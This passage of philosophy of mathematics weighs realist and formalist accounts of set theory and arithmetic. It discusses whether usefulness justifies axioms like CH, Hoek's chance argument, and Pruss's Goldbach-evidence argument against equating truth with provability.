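Usefulness gives a better explanation, at least for Gödel's method. An axiom that solves problems and simplifies proofs is worth using for that reason alone. The realist must also explain why a useful axiom about sets should be true, and it isn't clear why it should. A useful theory in physics makes predictions that could fail, but CH makes no predictions about calculations. A pluralist could also read Hoek's argument as a reason to model chance devices such as spinners in a universe where CH is false, which would not make CH false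 in other universes.

Arithmetic is harder for the non-realist to account for. Pruss (2018) observes that the checked cases of Goldbach's conjecture strongly support its truth but give much less support to its provability. Anyone who equates truth with provability therefore seems unable to explain how mathematicians treat this evidence. A formalist can reply that the cases support the prediction that nobody will ever find a counterexample. Similarly, a century without a contradiction in ZFC supports Kanovei's prediction that nobody will find one.

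Pruss compares his argument with the claim that scientific realism best explains why induction works in science. A realist about arithmetic can say that the formalist's prediction will succeed because every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, including those that nobody will check. The formalist has no such explanation. This explanation requires only that Pi-1 sentences have truth values, so it does not support realism about CH.
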